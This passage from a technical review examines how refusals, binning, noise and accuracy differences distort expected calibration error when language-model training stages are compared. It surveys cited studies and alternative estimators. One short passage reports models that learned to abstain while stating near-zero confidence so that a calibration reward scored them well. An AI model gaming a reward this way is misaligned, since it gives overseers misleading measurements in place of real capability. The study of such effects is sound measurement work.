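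and the gap is 0.17. (ECE can be larger than this gap but never smaller.) If the base model answered everything with a gap of 0.10, dropping the refusals would make tuning appear to halve the overconfidence, when in fact it raised it by 0.07.

If the researcher can't get those 300 answers, only 525 answers are known to be right. Accuracy on the whole set could be anything from 0.525, if all 300 would have been wrong, to 0.825, if all 300 would have been right.

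### Why an answer is missing

Four kinds of missing answer need different treatment.

- Safety and copyright refusals depend on the topic. The model may know the answer perfectly well, as Llama 2 7B Chat may have done when it refused every "moral scenarios" question in MMLU.
- "I don't know" depends on the model's uncertainty, which is the very thing a calibration study measures. These are the most damaging answers to drop.
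- Malformed output, such as a reply with no recognisable option, is often a fault of the prompt or the program that extracts the answer. Base models are especially prone to it.
- Reasoning that hits the token limit affects mainly reasoning models, and probably their hardest questions, which take the longest.

Researchers can often repair extraction failures and truncated replies by fixing the extraction program or raising the token limit. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gave reasoning models 4,000 tokens to think, then forced them to begin a final answer. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) counted empty and truncated replies as errors. Counting them this way is reasonable for measuring how useful a system is, but the confidence values for those replies are still missing.

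Refusals can be hard to distinguish from answers, since a reply like "I'm not sure, but probably 1912" could count as either. The model that Kirichenko and colleagues used to detect abstentions agreed with human labels 88% of the time. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) coded the same 1,000 replies twice, once with a grader and once with a rule applied only to the first sentence, to find out why two of its measures disagreed. If the coding rule changes between checkpoints, the effect could be mistaken for a change in the model.

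### The missing questions are usually harder

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) generated 5,000 short factual questions from Wikipedia and gave them to 13 instruct models. The table shows five of the models, and its last column adds the range of accuracy possible if the model had answered every question.

| Model | Refused | Right when it answered | Right out of all questions | Possible accuracy on all questions |
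|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1% | 51.6% | 8.7% | 8.7–91.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13.9% | 14.8% | 12.7% | 12.7–26.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52.0% | 62.7% | 30.1% | 30.1–82.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20.0% | 49.8% | 39.8% | 39.8–59.9% |
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 54.9% | 52.6% | 52.6–56.7% |

Llama 3.1 8B is nearly as accurate as GPT-4o when only answered questions are counted, but GPT-4o gave six times as many right answers. Comparing the 70B versions of Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3 comes closer to comparing training stages. Llama 3.3 was 13 points less accurate on the questions it answered, but it answered about 10 more questions in every 100 correctly. If Llama 3.3 did as well as Llama 3.1 on the questions that Llama 3.1 answered, it got only about 30% of the additional ones right. The Llama and Claude models also refused more often when the question came from an obscure Wikipedia page. Bang and colleagues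 didn't measure confidence or test base models, so their figures show how selective refusals are but not how refusals affect a calibration gap.

Refusals also depend on which answer options the prompt offers. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models on logic problems whose answer was true or false. When "Unknown" was added as a third option, the models chose it on 34.5% of the problems, and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. Adding "Unknown" to four-option questions lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points. An irrelevant word such as "Cerulean" had nearly the same effect as "Unknown", and one model wrote that it would use the word as a placeholder for uncertainty.

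Ling and colleagues then took the option away and asked the abandoned questions again. The models got about 66% right, where guessing would give 50%. If a model either knows the answer or guesses, the share $\alpha$ that it knows satisfies

$$\alpha + \frac{1-\alpha}{2} = 0.66$$

so $\alpha$ is about 0.32. In roughly a third of cases, then, the models abstained although they could work out the answer. The abandoned questions were still harder than average, since accuracy on the full set without the extra option was 79.4%.

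The difference in abstention rate between formats may depend as much on the kind of problem as on the number of options. Both logic datasets were built with "unknown" as a legitimate third answer, while the four-option questions always had a correct option. The letter labels don't explain the difference, since relabelling the true/false problems as A, B and C barely changed the abstention rate.

### What each remedy assumes

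Every method of handling missing answers relies on an assumption about them. The table shows six methods applied to the 1,000 questions above, assuming that each question has four options and that the base model answered all of the questions.

| Treatment of the 300 refusals | Tuned model's gap | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 0.05 | They resemble the answered questions |
| Keep only questions both models answered | 0.05 | Calibration on these questions is what matters |
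| Force an answer | 0.17 | Forcing doesn't change the answer or the confidence |
| Count each as a random guess at 25% confidence | 0.035 | The model knows nothing about them and is aware of that |
| Weight answers by the chance of answering | 0.07 | Refusals are random among similar questions |
| Calculate bounds | −0.265 to 0.335 | None |

Keeping only the shared questions tests both models on the same items, but it can create a false calibration error because one model's refusals determine which questions remain. Suppose a perfectly calibrated base model has confidence 0.60 on each of 100 questions and gets 60 right. The tuned model, which knows many of the same facts, answers 50 of the questions the base model got right and 20 of the 40 it got wrong. On these 70 shared questions, the base model's accuracy is 50/70, or 0.71, while its confidence is still 0.60, so it looks underconfident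 by 0.11.

ConfidenceBench, a benchmark of 200 private four-option questions, counts a refusal or unreadable reply as a random answer with 25% confidence. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), who describe the benchmark in *Confidence Bench*, chose this rule because dropping these replies would make the models that refuse most on hard questions look better than they are. They asked 15 commercial models each question three times, requesting an answer and a stated confidence.

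Most refusals were to questions asking for a particular word in a well-known text, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel. OpenAI and Gemini 2.5 models often declined these on copyright grounds, while Anthropic and Gemini 3 models almost never refused. GPT-5 Nano refused most often, in 18.7% of its 600 replies. Much of the difference in coverage between developers is therefore due to refusal policy rather than the models' uncertainty.

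The published results don't seem to follow the rule. Accuracy over 600 replies has to be a multiple of 1/600. After rounding, the reported accuracy matches such a multiple for all eight models that never refused, but not for five of the seven that did. The accuracy figures evidently leave refusals out, and the Brier scores may too. A random guess at 25% confidence has an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Including GPT-5 Nano's refusals at that value would raise its score from 0.133 to about 0.143 and remove its lead over GPT-5 with low reasoning effort.

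As a side effect, the rule penalises refusals only in models with a Brier score below 0.1875 and improves the scores of the rest. It also improves ECE for nearly every model, because each refusal counts as a perfectly calibrated guess. The gap in the table therefore falls to 0.035, below the figure from dropping the refusals.

Other fixed scores create similar problems. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives an abstention one point out of three, so a model scores higher by abstaining whenever it would average fewer than one correct fact out of three. Scoring an abstention as a wrong answer is even worse for measuring calibration, because a model can be almost perfectly calibrated by abstaining and stating a confidence near zero. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that models learned to do this when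 training rewarded accurate confidence.

Giving credit for refusals can also make a model falsely appear to improve. *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) tested a small model trained on a larger one's outputs, using questions where the context contradicts a stereotype. The model's score for following the context rose by 20 points, but it committed to an answer on only 60% of these questions, compared with 99% for the reference model. When only committed answers were counted, the gain was under 5 points.

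Weighting lets answered questions stand in for similar ones that the model refused. Each answer gets the weight $1/\pi(x)$, where $\pi(x)$ is the estimated chance that the model answers a question with characteristics $x$.

| | Answered | Confidence | Accuracy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (500) | 450 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.11 |
| Hard (500) | 250 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 2.00 |

After weighting, confidence is 0.76 and accuracy is 0.69. The gap between them rises from 0.05 to 0.07, still far from 0.17, because even within each group the model refuses the questions it can't answer. Weighting works better for copyright refusals, where the topic largely determines whether the model answers.

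Bounds avoid these assumptions but quickly become uninformative. With coverage $\kappa$ and a gap of $g$ on the answered questions, the full gap lies between

$$\kappa g - (1-\kappa) \quad \text{and} \quad \kappa g + (1-\kappa)$$

because each missing answer could be right with zero confidence or wrong with full confidence. If $g$ is 0.05, coverage has to exceed 95% before the bounds even establish that the model is overconfident. They are most useful for a few unclear cases. Terven and colleagues had three answers that a reviewer couldn't classify, so they repeated the analysis for all eight combinations of right and wrong.

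A curve of accuracy against coverage compares models at equal coverage instead of by a single gap. The researcher ranks each model's answers by confidence and plots the accuracy of the top 10%, the top 20% and so on, as percentages of all questions, including refused ones. This assumes that refused questions belong at the bottom of the ranking, and it measures how well confidence ranks answers, not whether the confidence values are accurate. Terven and colleagues show why both accuracy and coverage are needed. They compared two ways of deciding which of Qwen3-14B's answers to release on 2,000 trivia questions. A filter based on P(True) released 20.2% of the answers, with 23.0% of them wrong, while a trained selector released 30.9%, with 14.5% wrong. The selector is better on both measures, so the result doesn't depend on how one weighs coverage against accuracy. At the stricter of the two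 thresholds, the P(True) filter released only two answers, both correct, which is too few to give a meaningful error rate.

Forced choice is the best default for comparing stages because it keeps every question. The researcher can remove any "Unknown" option, ask for a best guess, and repeat the request when the model declines. Letter probabilities force a choice automatically. Since forcing may change the confidence a model states, the researcher should also report the results on voluntary answers and each checkpoint's coverage. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, similarly runs its analysis twice, first excluding refusals and then replacing them with each question's most common answer.

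### How training changes coverage

Standard grading gives models a reason to guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that if a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, any chance of being right makes guessing worthwhile. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. They propose telling the model that a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. With probability $p$ of being right, the expected score for answering is then

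$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $p > t$. At $t = 0.9$ a mistake costs 9 points, so the model should answer only if it is more than 90% sure. Reasoning training usually has the same incentive as the benchmarks, because its reward doesn't distinguish an abstention from a mistake.

The results fit that incentive. Kirichenko and colleagues tested models on 20 datasets containing over 35,000 questions that call for abstention, such as problems with missing information or false premises. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the instruct models they came from. Both were trained by distillation rather than RLVR, so they also tested the Tülu 3 lineage. SFT and DPO mostly raised abstention, although SFT sharply lowered it on questions with missing context. RLVR then lowered abstention. Tülu's training data included part of one of the test datasets, which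 may have inflated the gains from SFT and DPO.

The reasoning often included doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models internally recognise unsolvable problems but don't abstain. Calibration studies mostly use answerable questions, where reasoning training may affect abstention differently, although *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps* also found that models attempted more questions after this training.

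*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) compared the SFT and preference-tuned (DPO) versions of OLMo 2 on questions with flawed supporting documents. DPO raised the share of correct refusals at every model size, by a factor of 3.4 at 7B. A correct refusal had to name the right flaw from a list of codes, so some of the gain could come from following the format better. Among the leading models tested, GPT-4o refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered. Stated confidence was better calibrated for refusals than for answers (ECE of 0.226–0.519 against 0.406–0.580), so pooling the two would make a model that refuses more look better calibrated.

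Ling and colleagues found a similar effect of instruction tuning in Gemma 4. When "Unknown" was an answer option, the two smaller instruct models abstained more often than their base versions, but the difference nearly disappeared in the two larger ones.

If models are more overconfident on the questions they refuse, dropping missing answers distorts each step in a predictable direction.

| Step | Likely change in coverage | Model that dropping favours |
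|---|---|---|
| Base to SFT | Fewer malformed answers, more refusals | Unclear; the SFT model if refusals dominate |
| SFT to DPO | More refusals | The DPO model |
| DPO to RLVR | Fewer refusals | The DPO model |
| DPO to RLVR, with a short token limit | More unfinished answers | The RLVR model |

Refusals would therefore tend to hide damage from DPO and exaggerate damage from RLVR, but nobody has measured the size of either effect. Ling and colleagues found that forced answers were less accurate on abandoned questions, but those answers have no confidence scores. None of these studies calculated ECE for neighbouring checkpoints both with refusals dropped and with answers forced. The public OLMo 2 checkpoints would allow that test.

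## Computing the calibration error

ECE is easy to compute once every answer has a confidence and has been marked right or wrong, but the result is only an estimate of the true calibration error. The true error is the average distance between a model's confidence and its real chance of being right at that confidence. A finite test can't measure that chance directly. Binning approximates it, but introduces two errors, one that raises the estimate and one that lowers it.

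### Errors that cancel inside a bin

Suppose the bin from 0.9 to 1.0 holds 100 answers. Half have confidence 0.91, and 49 of those 50 are right. The other half have confidence 0.99, and 46 of those 50 are right. The model is underconfident by 0.07 on the first group and overconfident by 0.07 on the second. But the bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 0.95, so the bin adds nothing to ECE.

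Tuned models are more prone to binning bias than base models, because their saturated confidence falls almost entirely into the top bin. Narrower bins reduce this bias. In *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, Futami and Fujisawa (2024) prove that with $B$ bins of equal width it is at most $(1+L)/B$, where $L$ limits how steeply accuracy can change with confidence.

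### Noise that looks like miscalibration

Narrower bins also hold fewer answers, which causes the second error. Take a perfectly calibrated model and a bin of $n$ answers, all with confidence $p$. The bin's accuracy averages $p$ over many tests, but in any one test it misses by chance, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. ECE takes the absolute value of the miss, so chance errors above and below $p$ both count as miscalibration. For a roughly normal distribution, the average absolute miss is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.8, times the standard deviation:

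$$\mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\text{acc} - p\bigr| \approx 0.8\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 100 answers, that is 0.04 at a confidence of 0.5 and 0.008 at 0.99.

Two perfectly calibrated models can have different expected ECEs on the same 1,000 four-option questions. In this example, the base model's confidences are spread evenly from 0.25, the lowest possible value for the top option, to 1. Ten equal-count bins hold 100 answers each. The average of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ over that range is 0.42, so the base model's expected ECE is $0.8 \times 0.42 / \sqrt{100}$, or about 0.034. The tuned model always has confidence 0.99, so all 1,000 answers share one bin, and its expected ECE is $0.8 \times \sqrt{0.0099/1000}$, or about 0.0025. The tuned model's expected ECE is lower because its answers are nearly always right, so their correctness varies less, and because its single bin contains ten times as many answers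 as each of the base model's bins.

The noise therefore makes the base model look worse calibrated. The last row of the table adds a tuned model that really is overconfident. Its confidence is also 0.99, but only 89% of its answers are right.

| Model | True error | Expected ECE, 1,000 questions | Expected ECE, 285 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, confidence spread evenly | 0 | 0.034 | 0.063 |
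| Tuned, always 0.99, 99% right | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.005 |
| Tuned, always 0.99, 89% right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Noise adds almost nothing to the ECE in the last row, because a real gap of 0.10 is too large for chance to reverse its sign. A researcher comparing the first and last models would therefore report a rise in ECE of about 0.066 with 1,000 questions and 0.037 with 285, when the true rise is 0.10.

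Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues evidently used 285 questions, the same number as in the example. Their Llama 3.1 8B base model had an accuracy of 62.8% and an ECE of 0.066. The calibrated base model in the example would have an accuracy of 62.5% and an ECE of about 0.056 with ten equal-width bins, as in their paper. Most of the Llama model's measured error could therefore be noise, if its confidences were spread similarly and the paper scored only top answers (which the numbers below suggest). In that case, tuning worsened this model's calibration by more than the published difference.

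*The Confidence Trap* (2026) shows how little the noise affects a badly calibrated model. It computed the ECE of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 100 random subsets of each size from WinoBias, a 771-item test of gender bias. The mean ECE fell only from 0.263 with 50 items to 0.240 with 500. By contrast, the calibrated base model in the example would score about 0.15 on 50 questions, even though its true error is zero.

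### How many bins, and where

Futami and Fujisawa also bound the noise. For equal-width bins it is at most $\sqrt{2B\ln 2/n}$ on average, where $n$ is now the number of questions. Adding the two bounds and minimising the total gives a number of bins that grows as $n^{1/3}$. With a constant of 1, that means 10 bins for 1,000 questions and 6 for 285, but the result doesn't fix the constant. The bounds are also loose. With 1,000 questions, ten bins and $L = 1$, they add up to 0.32, several times the differences that calibration studies try to measure. Because binning lowers ECE and noise raises it, a measured ECE can be above or below the true error.

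The number of bins can change a conclusion. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a model's stated confidence, after recalibration, with the confidence a probe read from its activations on the same 842 questions.

| Source of confidence | ECE, 10 bins | ECE, 15 bins | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 0.033 | 0.037 | 0.171 |
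| Probe | 0.034 | 0.050 | 0.152 |

The two are tied with ten bins, but the probe looks clearly worse with 15. Yet the probe has the better Brier score, which is computed without bins, because it separates right answers from wrong ones more sharply. A perfectly calibrated probe with this much separation could have a ten-bin calibration error of up to about 0.034 from noise alone, so the ten-bin result is no evidence that the probe is miscalibrated.

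Models tend to state their confidence in a few round numbers, which can make ECE sensitive to the choice of bins. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that GPT-5.2's stated confidences on MMLU clustered on values such as 90, 95 and 100. The model's ECE differed by up to about 13% between 10 and 20 bins, because shifting a boundary can move a whole cluster into another bin.

Equal-width binning leaves some bins with few or no answers. A model's top choice among four options can't have a confidence below 0.25, so the lowest two of ten bins are always empty. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) avoids sparse bins by using equal-count bins, 11 of them for 1,000 questions. When a saturated model's confidences run from 0.90 to 0.999, equal-count bins also divide that range, so they can reveal the kind of cancellation described above.

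Equal-count bins work badly when confidences are exactly tied. If a calibrated model gives 0.99 to all 1,000 answers, splitting them into ten bins of 100 raises its expected ECE from 0.0025 to about 0.007 without adding any information. The error can be larger if the program breaks ties by the order of the questions in the file, because benchmark files are often sorted by subject. Suppose a model always has confidence 0.90 and is right 90% of the time, with five easy subjects at 100% and five hard ones at 80%. If each bin holds one subject, ECE is 0.10, although the model is perfectly calibrated in the usual sense. Tied answers should stay in one bin, or at least be shuffled before the split.

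### Scoring the top answer or all four

A four-option question can contribute one data point to the ECE calculation, for the option the model chose, or four, one for each option. Switching between these methods can halve the ECE.

Take a fully saturated model with accuracy $a$, which puts a confidence of 1 on its chosen option and 0 on the others. If only the top answer counts, every answer sits in the same bin, with confidence 1 and accuracy $a$, so

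$$\text{ECE}_{\text{top}} = 1 - a$$

If all four options count, a quarter of the points have confidence 1 and are correct with frequency $a$. The other three quarters have confidence 0, and each is correct with frequency $(1-a)/3$, since the right answer is somewhere among them whenever the model is wrong. Then

$$\text{ECE}_{\text{all}} = \tfrac{1}{4}(1-a) + \tfrac{3}{4}\cdot\frac{1-a}{3} = \frac{1-a}{2}$$

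The same ratio holds for less extreme models. If a model is overconfident in its top answers by $g$ on average, it must be underconfident in the other three options by a total of $g$, because the confidences and the true frequencies each add up to 1. The average error over all four options is then $2g/4$, as long as errors don't cancel inside a bin. With two options, the all-option and top-answer values are equal, and with ten, the all-option value is a fifth of the top-answer value.

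OpenAI plotted all four choices in the GPT-4 figure. If the company also calculated ECE from those points, the post-trained model's 0.074 could correspond to a top-answer ECE of about 0.15. A reader who compares 0.074 with a top-answer ECE from another paper would then underestimate GPT-4's miscalibration.

The text of a paper doesn't always settle which version its tables contain. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues write that they use the probabilities of all four options. For Gemma 3 4B with the chat template, they report an accuracy of 58.1%, an ECE of 0.421 and a Brier score of 0.416. A saturated model with this accuracy would have an ECE of 0.419 by its top answers and 0.209 by all four options. The reported value fits the first. (A few low-confidence answers that turned out to be right could explain the small excess over 0.419.)

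The Brier score rules out the second version. Over all four options, the squared errors for one question add up to at most 0.75 when the model's top answer is right, which happens when all four options have a confidence of 0.25. They add up to at most 2 when it is wrong. The average over options therefore can't exceed

$$\frac{0.581 \times 0.75 + 0.419 \times 2}{4} \approx 0.32$$

which is well below 0.416. The other saturated models fit the same pattern. Gemma 3 27B with the template, for example, has an accuracy of 74.5% and an ECE of 0.245, close to the top-answer limit of 0.255 and far from 0.128. So the table of letter probabilities almost certainly scores only the top answer, whatever the text says. The rise after tuning in all six models doesn't depend on this, but its size does: the average of 13.1 points would be roughly half as large under the scoring the paper describes. The paper's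 tables for P(True) and stated confidence do appear to cover all four options, each judged separately, so their values aren't comparable with those from letter probabilities.

### Measuring the bias by simulation

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, tested estimators on simulated models whose true calibration error they knew. They fitted two curves to the outputs of ten image classifiers, one for the distribution of confidence scores and one for accuracy at each confidence level. They then drew artificial test sets from these curves and compared each estimate with the true calibration error.

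As the derivation above predicts, ordinary ECE was most biased for perfectly calibrated models. Equal-count bins gave less bias than equal-width bins for every binned estimator. The bias also affected the choice of recalibration method. When the researchers used ordinary ECE to choose the best of three methods for each classifier, they chose correctly in three of ten cases, compared with seven when they used their own estimator.

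They also asked how large a test must be to detect miscalibration with a 5% false alarm rate. Detecting an error of 2% required more than 10,000 answers. With fewer than 500 answers, only errors above 10% were reliably detectable. Those simulations used evenly spread confidences and averaged squared gaps, which give more weight to large errors, so the numbers don't apply exactly to a language model's ECE. But they suggest that a study with 285 questions can establish a large rise in calibration error after tuning, while providing very little evidence about whether its base models are well calibrated.

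### Alternatives to fixed bins

Their own estimator, ECE-sweep, starts with two equal-count bins and adds more as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. It assumes that a model is never less accurate where it is more confident. This assumption is usually reasonable, but a model that is most confident about popular misconceptions would violate it. The method would then stop at a few wide bins, letting errors cancel. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses ECE-sweep for all its language-model measurements.

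Another approach, the debiased estimator, removes the noise algebraically. Let $u_i = y_i - c_i$ be the error on answer $i$, where $y_i$ is the outcome (1 or 0) and $c_i$ is the confidence. Squaring a bin's average error produces products of errors on different answers, as well as the square of each error. For a calibrated model, the products average to zero, but the squares are always positive, which creates the bias. The debiased estimator leaves out these squared terms. *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) gives the calculation and a confidence interval. The method still needs bins, and it estimates the squared error, so a uniform gap of 0.10 appears as 0.01. Roelofs and colleagues found the debiased estimator better than ECE-sweep for perfectly calibrated models and slightly worse for realistic ones.

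Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, take the same idea to its limit. Their rankECE sorts the answers by confidence and multiplies each error only by the next one:

$$\text{rankECE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1} u_i\,u_{i+1}$$

Neighbours have almost the same confidence, so if the model is overconfident there, both errors tend to be negative and their product positive. The method has no parameters to tune, and on average its estimate never exceeds the true squared calibration error. In simulations, and on sentiment classifiers for Amazon reviews, its estimates were closer to the true value than binned estimates were. The basic version assumes that no two confidences are equal, but an appendix extends it to ties. Without that extension, the order of a saturated model's tied answers would be arbitrary, and a file sorted by subject would again create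 false miscalibration.

The paper also derives a test for perfect calibration from rankECE. For the evenly spread base model with 1,000 questions, the estimate must exceed about 0.010 to be significant at the 5% level, which is equivalent to a uniform gap of 0.10. Because the test can detect many shapes of miscalibration, it has low sensitivity to any particular one.

Smooth ECE addresses a different weakness, which is that tiny changes in confidence can cause large jumps in the true calibration error. Suppose a model has confidence 0.5 on every answer and half are right. If its confidence moves to 0.501 on the right answers and 0.499 on the wrong ones, the true calibration error jumps from 0 to about 0.5. *Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2023) removes such jumps by averaging each error with those at nearby confidences, giving closer ones more weight. The method searches for the averaging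 width that equals the calibration error it reports. If smooth ECE is 0.05, some adjustment that moves confidences by no more than 0.05 on average would make the model perfectly calibrated.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports smooth ECE alongside the ten-bin version, but smoothing can hide detail. In *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024), it made two recalibration methods much harder to tell apart, and memory limits restricted the researchers to plotting 5,000 test items. The names and abbreviations are also easy to confuse. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists a "smooth ECE" and a "smooth calibration error" that both differ from the smooth ECE discussed here. The second is abbreviated SCE, as is static calibration error, which Oh and Hwang used.

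The last alternative treats calibration error as something another model could fix. V-ECE, which Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, introduced, divides the answers into five parts. It fits a recalibration curve on four of them and uses the curve on the fifth only to decide whether each confidence is too low ($s_i = +1$) or too high ($s_i = -1$). The estimate is

$$\text{V-ECE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\,(y_i - c_i)$$

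averaged over the five parts. If the curve has found a real pattern, the signs agree with the errors on answers it hasn't seen, and the sum is positive. If it has only fitted noise, the terms average out to zero. The method therefore doesn't overestimate on average, unlike ordinary ECE, which judges the model on the same answers that it used to draw the curve. It can also report overconfidence and underconfidence separately.

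Berta and colleagues compared 17 estimators on 176 classifiers of tabular data, using simulated labels so that they knew the true errors. Most estimators that fit and score on the same answers overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of the tests, compared with 13% to 34% for the versions of V-ECE. Fitting the default curve took about 1.6 seconds per 1,000 answers on a laptop. But for the ordinary, unsquared calibration error, default V-ECE was only about as accurate as plain ECE with 15 equal-count bins. The methods that fit and score on the same answers were also better at ranking the eight models for each dataset by calibration error. Comparing training stages requires such a ranking, so V-ECE is a useful check rather than a replacement for ECE.

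| Estimator | What it estimates | Assumes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE-sweep | Calibration error | Accuracy never falls as confidence rises | Still biased upwards for calibrated models |
| Debiased | Squared error | Bins narrow enough to avoid cancellation | Can be negative; needs a bin count |
| rankECE | Squared error | Few ties; accuracy varies smoothly | Weak test with few questions |
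| Smooth ECE | Roughly the distance to a calibrated model | Small shifts in confidence don't matter | Can blur real differences |
| V-ECE | Calibration error, usually a little low | The fitted curve gets the direction right | Some computing; weaker at ranking models |

### From two ECE values to a difference

No single estimator is best for both a base model, whose confidences are spread out, and a tuned model, whose confidences are close to 1, so a comparison should use several. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) is a good example. It reports ECE with 10, 15 and $n^{1/3}$ bins, both equal-width and equal-count, as well as a smoothed version, and it evaluates every method only on the questions they all share.

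1. Score the top answer with ten equal-count bins, keeping ties together, and say so. Add the all-option value if earlier papers used it.
2. Repeat with 15 bins, with equal-width bins, and with at least one estimator that needs no bins.
3. Report average confidence minus accuracy for each model. This needs no bins and has no upward bias, though overconfidence on some answers can cancel underconfidence on others.
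4. Simulate a perfectly calibrated version of each model. Keep its confidences, mark each answer right with a probability equal to its confidence, and calculate ECE in the same way. A thousand repetitions show how much ECE to expect from noise alone.
5. Use a paired bootstrap for the difference. Draw as many questions as the test contains, with replacement, and keep both models' answers to every question drawn. Recalculate both ECEs and subtract, then repeat at least 1,000 times.

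The bootstrap should draw the same questions for both models, because both tend to fail on the same hard questions and separate draws would ignore this. When all four options count, it should still draw whole questions, since the four points from one question aren't independent. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used a paired bootstrap with 1,000 repetitions to compare answers from the assistant and the user, but they give no interval for the effect of tuning on letter probabilities. For most of their models, the effect is too large to need one. The exception is Llama 3.1 70B, where tuning alone raised ECE by 2.2 points. With 285 questions, that increase could be chance.

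The bootstrap measures how much a difference varies, but it adds to the bias because each resample brings new noise on top of the noise already in the data. For the calibrated base model with 1,000 questions, ECE averages about 0.034 in the original test and 0.048 in the resamples. The saturated model's ECE barely changes, so the bootstrap interval for the rise in ECE after tuning is too low.

If the base model scores 0.035 and its simulated baseline, a calibrated twin, averages 0.034, there is no evidence of miscalibration. If the tuned model scores 0.100 and its twin 0.003, nearly all of its error is real. The best estimate of the rise is then close to 0.10, although the measured values differ by only 0.065. Subtracting each model's baseline works here, but it overcorrects when a model with spread confidences is badly calibrated, because noise adds much less to a large gap than to a small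 one. In that case it is safer to report the measured values next to their baselines and use V-ECE or the debiased estimator to estimate the size of the difference. If the sign of the difference changes with the number of bins, the test was too small to determine which model is better calibrated.

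## Allowing for differences in accuracy and in overall confidence

ECE depends on two things, how confident a model is and how often it is right, and tuning can change either. Suppose a model gives every answer the same confidence $q$, and a share $a$ of its answers are correct. Then

$$\text{ECE} = |a - q|, \qquad \text{Brier} = q^2 + a(1 - 2q)$$

If $q$ is 0.95, raising accuracy from 0.60 to 0.80 lowers ECE from 0.35 to 0.15 and the Brier score from 0.36 to 0.18. Training that raised accuracy this much by teaching the model more facts would therefore cut its calibration error by more than half without changing its confidence.

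The lower ECE reflects a real benefit, since a user who takes "95%" at face value is better off with the more accurate model. But it doesn't show that training improved the model's judgment of its own answers, which is usually what researchers want to know when they compare training stages.

Accuracy affects ECE less when a model's confidence rises and falls with its accuracy. Kadavath and colleagues plotted ECE against accuracy for every task in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, and saw no noticeable correlation. They tested base models, whose confidence fell on the harder tasks. A saturated model has nearly the same confidence on every task, so its ECE depends almost entirely on its accuracy.

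### Matching models by their right and wrong answers

In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy affects published comparisons and proposed a correction. They compared small and large versions of Qwen2.5 (7B and 72B), Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) and GPT-OSS (20B and 120B). Five more pairs each consisted of one model run at two levels of reasoning. The researchers took questions from two factual datasets (FreshQA and TriviaQA) and three reasoning tests (GPQA Diamond, LiveBench and MMLU-Pro). They measured confidence by a stated percentage, by P(True), and by agreement among ten sampled answers.

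Across 40 comparisons (eight model pairs on five datasets), the difference in accuracy correlated with the difference in ECE at −0.67, so the larger a model's lead in accuracy, the lower its ECE tended to be relative to the other model's. The 95% interval is −0.81 to −0.45, but it is probably too narrow because the same models appear in many of the comparisons.

They propose three "views" to remove the effect of accuracy. Let $z_i$ be 1 if answer $i$ is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let models $A$ and $B$ have accuracies $a_A > a_B$.

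The instance-aligned view keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong:

$$D_{\text{IA}} = \{\, i : z_i^{(A)} = z_i^{(B)} \,\}$$

The two models have the same accuracy on this set by construction. It contained 78% of the questions in the median comparison and at least 55% in every comparison.

The distribution-aligned view keeps every question but gives the stronger model's answers new weights, so that its weighted accuracy equals the weaker model's:

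$$w_i = \begin{cases} a_B / a_A & \text{if answer } i \text{ is right} \\ (1 - a_B)/(1 - a_A) & \text{if answer } i \text{ is wrong} \end{cases}$$

In the candidate-aligned view, both models judge the same answers. For question $i$, the pool $U_i$ contains the answer from each model. If $e_i(s)$ is a model's confidence that answer $s$ is correct and $y_i(s)$ is 1 or 0, its Brier score is

$$\frac{1}{\sum_i |U_i|} \sum_i \sum_{s \in U_i} \big(e_i(s) - y_i(s)\big)^2$$

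Yang and colleagues compute ECE over the same pool. The table shows how the views affect the results for one pair of models, Qwen2.5 7B and 72B, on TriviaQA with stated confidence. The 7B model was right 41.4% of the time and the 72B model 71.7%.

| View | ECE, 7B | ECE, 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.328 | 0.206 |
| Instance-aligned | 0.270 | 0.276 |
| Distribution-aligned | 0.328 | 0.400 |
| Candidate-aligned | 0.284 | 0.186 |

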